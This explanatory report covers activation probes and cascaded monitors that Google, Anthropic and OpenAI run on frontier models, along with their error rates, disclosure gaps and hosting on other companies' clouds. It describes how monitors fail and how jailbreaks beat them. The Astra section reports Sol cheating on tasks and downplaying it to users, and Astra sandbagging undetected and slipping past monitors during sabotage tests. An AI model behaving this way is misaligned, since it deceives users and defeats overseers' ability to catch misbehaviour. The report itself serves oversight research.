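# Who runs activation monitors on deployed frontier AI models

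## What an activation monitor does and what a claim about one asserts

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state as the model runs and raises an alert when it finds signs of misuse by the user, such as seeking help with a cyberattack, or misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving the user or tampering with files it should not touch. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run activation monitors on their own models, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what the monitors do. Alternatively, the company that hosts a model could run the monitor, an outside auditor could test it, or a government could demand to see its results. How much an outsider should believe under each arrangement depends on what the monitor computes, where that computation can be done, and how often the monitor errs.

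### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the result to pick the next token, then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

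Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token. Engineers usually record them at one layer as a vector, h. In the four open models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), h has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses vectors from layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

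People usually can't interpret a single entry of h, but the vectors as a whole show patterns. Harmful requests tend to produce vectors in a somewhat different region from harmless ones, and a flat boundary often separates the two groups fairly well.

### The probe

The simplest activation monitor, a linear probe, is such a boundary. It consists of one weight for each entry of h, which together form a vector w, and an offset b. Its score for a token is

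s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and a standard formula, the sigmoid, squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The monitor raises an alert if p exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.73. The monitor would raise an alert at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

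The weights are learned from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual method, which is to fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to one layer's activations. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is high on examples labelled "harmful" and low on the rest. A few hundred examples can be enough, according to Tsatsos. The labels determine what the probe is trained to detect, and two companies that both say they detect "cyber misuse" may have labelled quite different things. If a designer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, p will be far too high for traffic in which harm is rare, so it is a probability only in a loose sense.

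A session contains thousands of tokens, and the designer has to merge their scores into one. Averaging them fails badly on long inputs, because 200 high-scoring tokens barely change the average of 900,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested an averaging linear probe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe missed 14% of short cyberattack requests and 99% of requests that sat among whole repositories of code. Taking a running average and keeping its highest value cut the misses on long prompts to below 2%, but the probe then flagged almost 14% of harmless long prompts. A more elaborate probe missed 3% and wrongly flagged just over 1%. The claim "we use a probe" can therefore describe anything from a working safeguard to one that misses nearly all harmful requests in some inputs.

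### How it differs from a text monitor

A text monitor is a separate language model that judges the text going into and out of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it needs about a million times less computation than a text monitor.

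In their test, probes used less compute than text monitors but were also weaker. With thresholds set so that 1% of harmless cases raised an alert, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations (those that could lead to significant harm) and the best text monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither probes nor most text monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

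Monitors can therefore be arranged in a cascade, in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. An early workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, so each can catch some of what the other misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a flag from the first-stage probe only sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, without blocking it. In a trial on production traffic, the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) likewise lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer.

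An operator can redirect a text monitor by rewriting its instructions, and can prompt it to give reasons. A probe needs new examples for each new target and outputs only a number, so a person or another system has to read the conversation to find out what the alert was about. Probes also may not distinguish harmful intent from harmful-sounding wording. Tsatsos found that they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, and concluded that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

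An activation monitor needs access to the model's activations, while a text monitor can run wherever the conversation is sent. This is the difference that matters most for who can run a monitor. Activations exist briefly in the memory of the chips that run the model, so whoever wants to compute w·h has to do it there or get the host, the operator of those computers, to send the activations out. Sending them involves far more data than sending the text. At two bytes per entry, a vector of 5,120 entries takes up about 10 kilobytes for one token at one layer, so a session of 10,000 tokens produces roughly 100 megabytes per layer, compared with perhaps 50 kilobytes of text. A party that has both the text and the model's weights can instead recompute the activations by running the text through its own copy of the model. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download.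 With a closed model, the interpretability researcher's post *Rogue AI agents* argues, a business customer sees outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not activations, and has to trust the provider for anything that depends on them.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Take a service with 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90%, which is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is the share of harmless sessions it flags by mistake. Both figures look good. A day's results are these:

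| | Harmful | Harmless | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of some 5,090 alerts are right, or 1.8%. In general, if a share π of sessions is harmful, R is the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of correct alerts (the precision) is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

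When harm is rare, π is tiny and the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same monitor would reach a precision of 99.4% on a test set that was half harmful.

Published tests tend to resemble that test set more than they resemble the service. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read the records of AI agents' actions, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, a detector with respectable headline scores produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Those detectors did not read activations, but the same formula applies to detectors that do. McKenzie and colleagues also split their test sets evenly between positive and negative examples.

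For half of its alerts to be correct at the same recall, the example's monitor would need a false-positive rate of 0.009%. A cascade, in which a second monitor checks the sessions flagged by the first, is an easier way to reach that precision. Suppose the second monitor examines the 5,090 flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful and 50 harmless sessions, so 62% of the remaining alerts are correct, but nine more harmful sessions are missed. The calculation optimistically assumes that the second monitor is still this accurate on the sessions the first one wrongly flagged.

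Without a second stage, people have to sort the alerts themselves. At five minutes a session, 5,090 alerts would take 53 reviewers a full eight-hour day. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which draws on automated checks of an educational AI product, reports that even at a 1% false-positive rate, false alarms far outnumber the rare real failures and overwhelm the analysts. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Anthropic engineers Zhang, Xia and colleagues address the same problem by having Claude assess its own conversations, at a 1% false-positive rate, and assign priority scores that rank them for human review.

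### Who sets the threshold and reads the alerts

Someone has to use judgment to choose where on this scale a service sits. Kramár and colleagues picked their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security a weight of 2. This ordering makes sense for a company with a vast number of innocent users. A government worried about attacks on power stations might well give missed attacks more weight than false alarms, and the same probe would then flag different people.

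AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Someone must decide which of these follows an alert, and a Canadian case shows why that decision matters. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the account then went to human review. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's own threshold for a referral. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under its newer criteria, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised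 to the town, as the German broadcaster DW reported. British Columbia has sued, and its attorney general says that OpenAI refused to hand over the chat history, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. O'Leary does not say whether the detector read text or activations, but the dispute would be the same either way, because one company chose the threshold, read the conversations, decided what followed and kept the record.

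Several parties could do some of the work of monitoring activations. The developer trained the model and knows its internals best. A deployer, which offers or uses a model it did not train, knows its own customers and what they normally ask for. The host runs the machines that hold the activations, though it may not understand them. An outside auditor sees what the other parties agree to show, while a regulator can compel them to show it, as far as the law allows. One company often has several of these roles.

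What they would be sharing out is four separate powers:

- designing the monitor, which includes choosing the labelled examples and the threshold
- running it on live traffic
- seeing its alerts, and with them the conversations of the people it flagged
- checking that it works as described

Whoever designs a probe needs activations from the model but no access to customers. Running it requires access to the host's machines, or at least to a secure enclave on them, which is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. Some arrangements already partly separate these roles. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that aims to build an open collection of rules for reading activations, like the rules security teams share for detecting malicious software. Outsiders could then write the rules that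 a host runs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to offer some business customers a service that flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

How much an outsider can check about a monitor depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for instance some activations. White-box access opens all the internals and lets the outsider retrain the model. The paper defines these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they also apply to monitors. A black-box tester can send harmful requests and see whether the service blocks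 them, but learns nothing about a monitor that only alerts the company's staff. A grey-box tester can fit their own probe and see what recall is achievable. A white-box tester who also has the developer's w, b and threshold can rebuild the monitor and measure its errors. Finding out what ran on a given day's traffic still requires logs and operating records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access is often black-box only and still depends on the developer's discretion.

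### The five parts of a monitoring claim

A company that says it monitors its model with activation probes is making five claims, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

1. *The monitor reads the model actually served.* This is false if the company fitted and tested the probe on one version of the model and now serves another. The damage varies. Tsatsos compared models with successors trained from them and found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, while old probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. Good ranking does not rescue a fixed threshold, however: if all scores drift upwards, the order stays the same and the false alarms multiply.

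2. *It covers the stated traffic.* This is false if some product, customer or internal use bypasses the monitor. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's own report, according to which its monitor of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

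3. *It detects as well as stated.* This is false if the recall and false-positive rate come from test data that differ from real traffic, as short prompts differ from long ones. Recall is especially hard to pin down, because outside a worked example nobody knows how many sessions were harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, a figure that leaves out whatever both of them missed.

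4. *It leads to action.* This is false if alerts pile up unread, or if the promised response does not follow. The claim has to name the response, since OpenAI did act on the Tumbler Ridge account and later apologised for not having done more.

5. *It looks for nothing else.* This is false if the operator also runs probes for things it has not disclosed, such as users' political views or state of health. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues float the idea of more than 50 probes on every interaction, each for a different concept, as a safety net. An extra probe costs next to nothing and changes nothing that a user could notice, so an outsider who wants to rule one out has to account for every program that can read the activations.

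## Google, Anthropic and OpenAI monitoring their own models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each design, run, read and check the activation monitors on their own models. By January 2026, Google and Anthropic both had cascades that begin with a probe, according to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier*. OpenAI added activation monitors in July. The companies look for different harms at different points in a conversation and publish different amounts about the results.

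### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because security staff routinely ask questions that closely resemble an attacker's, and ordinary programming requests look somewhat similar too.

Most of the trouble came from long prompts, where averaging drowns out a short harmful passage. An attention probe, a design from earlier research, ought to do better because it learns which tokens to take seriously. It gives each token j a harm score, v·yⱼ, and a weight, e^(q·yⱼ). Here yⱼ stands for the token's activations after a small neural network has processed them, and q and v are lists of numbers that the probe learns in training. The output is a weighted average:

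f = Σ e^(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σ e^(q·yⱼ)

The weights help less as the prompt grows. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token. The passage carries 99% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 other tokens, but only 10% in a prompt with 900,000. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

The obvious remedy, training on long prompts, made training more than ten times as expensive because the computers have to move every token's activations through memory. At 10 kilobytes per token, a 900,000-token prompt takes up about 9 gigabytes per layer. The researchers therefore kept training on shorter prompts and changed how the probe combines its scores.

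Their MultiMax design has several scorers, called heads. Each head takes the highest score it gives to any token in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, so the harmful passage keeps its full effect however long the prompt is. A second design takes an attention-weighted average over each ten-token window as it slides along the prompt and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token should matter less. The team also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, and found one that outperformed the older kinds of probe.

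Using the maximum score across a prompt's windows makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because each additional window is another chance to cross the threshold. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, and the windows were independent, a prompt with 1,000 windows would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one with 900,000 windows 59% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the true figures would differ, but this effect may partly explain why the running-average probe flagged almost 14% of harmless long prompts.

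The best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when instructed to, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google's cascade combines a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts that score below the probe's lower threshold pass, those above its upper threshold count as attacks, and only those in between go to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

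Kramár and colleagues write that these findings "informed" Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. That statement doesn't identify the deployed probe as one of those tested, or establish that the error rates carry over. The harmless test prompts included real user traffic, stripped of personal information, so the false-alarm rates partly reflect daily use. The miss rates come from collections of attack prompts and are only reliable if those prompts resemble what attackers actually send. The experiments covered only probes that read prompts, and Kramár and colleagues leave probes that read the model's answers to future work.

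### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system also checks the model's answers. It guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used language models to check prompts and answers separately, which refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute use by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced it with an exchange classifier, a single model that evaluates the answer in light of the prompt. This was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute than the predecessor, so they turned to probes to reduce compute use.

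The probe is linear and scores every token, using activations from one layer or from several concatenated layers. People label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score an answer as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may open with fifty innocent tokens, and a probe trained to score those as harmful would flag many harmless exchanges too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens most relevant to the label, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and later tokens as harmful.

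They also smooth the scores. During training, the raw score at each token (the s of the linear probe, before the sigmoid) gives way to the average of the last M scores:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

If M = 4 and four consecutive tokens score −3, −2, 5 and −3, their average is −0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.32. The third token alone would give p ≈ 0.99 and set off almost any monitor. Four tokens that score 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives p ≈ 0.92. The probe therefore classifies content as harmful only when several consecutive tokens score high.

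A probe like this is weak on its own but good enough for the first stage of a cascade. In 2025 Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In an intermediate version of the cascade without probes, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a second model that used three times as much compute. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it screens, the first stage averages 0.33 units across all exchanges and the second 0.1, so the first stage uses 77% of the total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe that reuses existing activations removes nearly all of that 77%.

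The intermediate version, with other engineering improvements, used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. The version with probes used a further 8 times less, for a total reduction of more than 40 times. Removing the first stage explains a factor of about 4, so the second stage must have come to use less compute too. It now combines a probe with a separate classifier, because the two pick up partly different signals.

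The 0.05% flag rate, or 500 flags per million exchanges, comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system ran on real traffic without acting on what it found. The rate is good evidence that the system would rarely bother ordinary users, because even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%. It doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

Anthropic tested the system by red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. The participants spent over 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most or all questions in a field. They had eight target questions about weapons, and language models graded the answers against a list of criteria. No participant got answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's, and the system had the fewest serious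 vulnerabilities per attempt of any that Anthropic tested.

The comparison rests on a small number of serious vulnerabilities. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old classifiers, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier and 5 in 569,000 against the intermediate cascade. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The 1,700 hours show how hard the final system was for the people who took part, and more capable attackers might have done better.

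Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment, the text-based method in which Claude judges its own conversations, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. An estimate of the older monitors' recall based on the cases known in May would therefore have been too high. Self-assessment flags 94% of the conversations that a stronger Anthropic classifier ranks as high priority, but this figure also leaves out any misuse that both miss.

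### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI calls its activation monitors activation classifiers. It introduced them with GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers run on Sol and Terra. According to *Rogue AI agents*, they inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.

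OpenAI's activation monitors intervene while the model is writing. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. Because a false alarm only causes a pause, OpenAI can use a more sensitive classifier than it could if each alert ended the conversation. It reserves this mechanism for higher-risk uses.

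Activation classifiers also help screen all conversations with Sol and Terra. This first tier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. It combines the activation classifiers with an updated version of the topic classifiers OpenAI used before. If any of them flags a conversation, a second tier reviews it, using a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy to decide whether to block the answer.

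OpenAI tested the whole chain on deliberately difficult examples, which included borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic cases. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, recall would have been 74.9% using prompts alone and 79.8% using answers alone. The first tier must have flagged at least as many cases as the whole chain did, but the published results don't separate the activation classifiers from the older ones. Recall on live traffic could be higher, because these examples were hard, or lower, because attackers may try things that OpenAI didn't anticipate.

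These figures come without a false-positive rate. OpenAI does say that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they can cause friction for innocent users. The increase could mean that OpenAI is catching many more attackers, stopping many more legitimate users, or both.

Makelov, Xu and colleagues published *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* on OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites the post alongside the Google and Anthropic papers. All three companies have published research on how to build these monitors, so other developers can copy their methods.

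By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra's protections against misuse build on those of GPT-5.6, including the activation classifiers. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI also expanded the context its monitors use, so that they can catch abuse spread across conversations.

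OpenAI added a second kind of monitoring for Astra, aimed at misbehaviour by the model itself. It covers all external use in which Astra operates tools, such as running code or browsing. A set of classifiers checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When another company's software calls Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

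In describing this second system, OpenAI mentions reasoning and actions but not activations. It says the system parallels its internal one, which starts with activation probes. Beyond the model-based reviewer, OpenAI lists an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The word "parallels" is too loose to establish that the external system also has a probe layer, though it would be natural for it to have one.

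### Astra's written reasoning

Models like Sol and Astra write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. This text has been the most useful evidence for monitoring them. AISI tested Sol before its release. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, monitors that read Sol's reasoning remained effective, while monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. When Sol cheated on a task, it often called this cheating in its reasoning but played it down in its message to the user.

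Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of that control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them when asked to carry out sabotage.

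Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which makes them less alarming. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning. But monitors are needed for the times when a model misbehaves, and Astra's reasoning would then be less help than Sol's.

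OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought. It didn't mention activations in that passage, but reading them is an obvious candidate, since its internal monitoring includes probes. Forkast also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats some of its internal processing before it produces a token, so it can do more work without leaving a written trace. The extra passes still produce activations, which a probe could in principle read if someone has examples of misbehaviour to train it on.

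If the best evidence of misbehaviour moves from written reasoning to activations, fewer people will be able to examine it. OpenAI could give Sol's reasoning to AISI as text, which anyone at the institute could read or search. To use Astra's activations, AISI would need labelled examples and either the weights or OpenAI's help. AISI warned in December 2026 that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

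### What the companies disclose

The published accounts of the three companies' monitors cover the following:

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Miss rates on test prompts about cyberattacks | Results of red-teaming | 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on a set of hard examples |
| Coverage | Prompts in "user-facing" versions of Gemini, for cyberattacks | Prompts and answers, for weapons | Sol and Terra, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
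| Threshold | How the researchers chose it in tests | The share of traffic flagged in a trial | Withheld |
| Number of alerts | Not given | A rate of 0.05% in the same trial | Ten times more blocking than before, with no starting figure |
| Action taken | An unspecified "misuse mitigation" | Refusal | A pause, a second check and a block; limits or bans for some accounts |

None of these accounts gives recall on live traffic, partly because it is hard to measure. A company would have to take a random sample of the conversations its monitor did not flag and check them for harm. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, 10 of the 994,910 unflagged sessions were harmful, so human reviewers would read about 100,000 sessions for each harmful one they found. A stronger classifier can do most of the reading, as in Anthropic's work on self-assessment. Both methods require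 access to all users' conversations, which only the developer or the host is likely to have.

The other gaps would be easier to fill. Each company could report how many alerts its monitors raise and how many of those lead to a block, a human review or a ban. OpenAI comes closest to reporting how it responds to alerts. It describes what happens at each step and lists the measures it may take against an account, but doesn't report how often it takes them. Its October post has a section on what its monitors have been finding in internal traffic, which comes from its own staff and agents.

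The recall figures can't be used to rank the companies. Google's miss rates and OpenAI's recall both concern cyberattacks, but the two companies used different examples, and OpenAI deliberately picked hard ones. Anthropic measured how often people could defeat its system on questions about weapons, which is a different quantity.

### Arguments for and against developer control

The developer has a practical advantage because it holds the weights, the activations and the labelled examples, and it knows when the model is about to change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on the internal geometry of one version of a model, and OpenAI trains its classifiers separately for each model. A developer can refit a probe before it releases an update, whereas an outsider would have to wait for access to the new version while it was already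 serving users.

OpenAI's system has to stop an answer partway through, so the probe must run alongside the model and return its result immediately. An outside organisation could supply the probe, but it could hardly run it during each answer without slowing the answer down. An outsider who recomputed the activations from text would also lose the compute savings that make probes attractive. These are good reasons to run the probe on the developer's machines, but they matter less in deciding who should choose the labels, see the alerts or check the results.

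Developers also argue that the details of a monitor must stay secret. Attackers can evade monitors, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Knowing a monitor's weights, threshold and exact rules would make it easier to evade. OpenAI says it published only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards partly to withhold information that could help attackers.

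The argument for secrecy is sound for some details and weak for others. A probe's weights and training examples would be useful to an attacker and of little interest to the public. The number of alerts last month, or the share that a person reviewed, would help an attacker very little. Coverage falls in between, because a list of unmonitored products would also help attackers choose targets. Yet OpenAI has said publicly that Luna lacks the activation classifiers that Sol and Terra have, so it evidently considers some of this information safe to publish.

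A company can also share details with outside testers while keeping them from the public. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its second-tier monitor and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Four private red-teaming firms received much of the same. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing produced a very different result. The contrast shows how much a reassuring result can depend on who does the testing and what they can see. It doesn't show that Anthropic's monitor is better, because the two tests covered different subjects and different systems, and AISI could see far more of the defences.

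The main objection to developer control is that developers have a commercial interest in how strict the monitoring is. False alarms annoy paying customers and extra checks cost money, while most of the harm from a missed attack falls on other people. OpenAI writes that it will keep reducing the impact of GPT-5.6's safeguards on innocent users while maintaining protection against attacks, but outsiders have no figures to judge whether it does both. OpenAI also has a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe traced to its model would hurt it badly, and the company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the protections. Still, a company that has to weigh lost sales against harm to strangers is a poor choice to judge that balance alone.

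At present the developer usually decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. After a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI determined that GPT-5.6's safeguards were sufficient for general release, even though AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had raised the same problem with the previous model. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, OpenAI released the model to the public anyway, and readers had no way of knowing whether the safeguards were good enough.

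Outsiders have begun to check some of the companies' monitors, as in METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks inside OpenAI with access to its code and staff. Rein and Kaufman examined how much of the company's internal agent activity its monitors covered, and wrote a 61-page report for its researchers and security staff.

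## Closed models on other companies' clouds and in government service

Many businesses use closed models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model's activations may then exist only on machines the developer doesn't control. To keep its monitor running there, the developer has to hand the monitor to the cloud company or operate the model on that company's machines itself. The cloud companies publish rules on who may read customers' prompts, but the rules don't mention activation monitors. It is not public whether any activation monitors run on these clouds.

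### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software for running the model into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers. That software could include a probe, which AWS could run without knowing how it was trained. But the alerts would stay with AWS, and the developer would need AWS's help to check whether the probe still worked.

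The rules on who reads prompts on Amazon Bedrock changed twice in 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated checks with no human review. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, AWS required the model's users to let their data be shared with Anthropic, and Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Bedrock had become a "passthrough". By November, AWS had stopped sharing the data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and answers from the Fable models for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access.

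Google Cloud logs every prompt and answer for Claude Fable and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google and the models' developers both use automated tools to search these logs for abuse, and Google employees may read flagged prompts. For most Gemini models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from that logging by default, so a large company may face less scrutiny than a small one that accepted the standard terms online.

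Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of where the Claude data goes. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that retained data stays in Google's cloud. One account may be out of date, or Anthropic's tools may read the data inside Google's cloud.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, monitoring arrangements depend on the model's developer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and doesn't make prompts available to OpenAI. If Microsoft's automated system finds signs of abuse, AI models review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, and Microsoft employees may then review them too. Anthropic operates the Claude service, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that content flagged on those machines stays there for Anthropic to review,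 while the scores from its safety classifiers go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether any of those scores come from a probe. The Fable models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure, although customers buy them through Microsoft.

The main differences, as of late 2026, are these:

| | Who runs the model | Who looks for abuse | What the developer receives | Who can avoid storage or human review |
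|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, including its staff | No prompts or answers | Customers eligible for a special Anthropic programme |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, by automated means | No prompts or answers | Eligible customers, on request |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Not stated | Google and Anthropic | The companies' accounts conflict | Projects that Anthropic approves |
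| OpenAI's main models on Google Cloud | Google | Google and OpenAI | Not stated | Projects that OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, including its staff | No prompts or answers | Certain customers, if Microsoft approves |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged content and classifier scores | Eligible customers, with stricter rules for Fable |

These differences make it hard to say which deployments are monitored. OpenAI says that activation classifiers run on Sol and Terra. Google sells both models through its cloud, but it is not public whether the classifiers run on those copies. A customer who read only OpenAI's system card might reasonably assume that they do.

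### What customers opt out of

Many companies can't let a supplier keep their data, and some negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Azure offers "modified abuse monitoring", which stops the storage of prompts for human review, but only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

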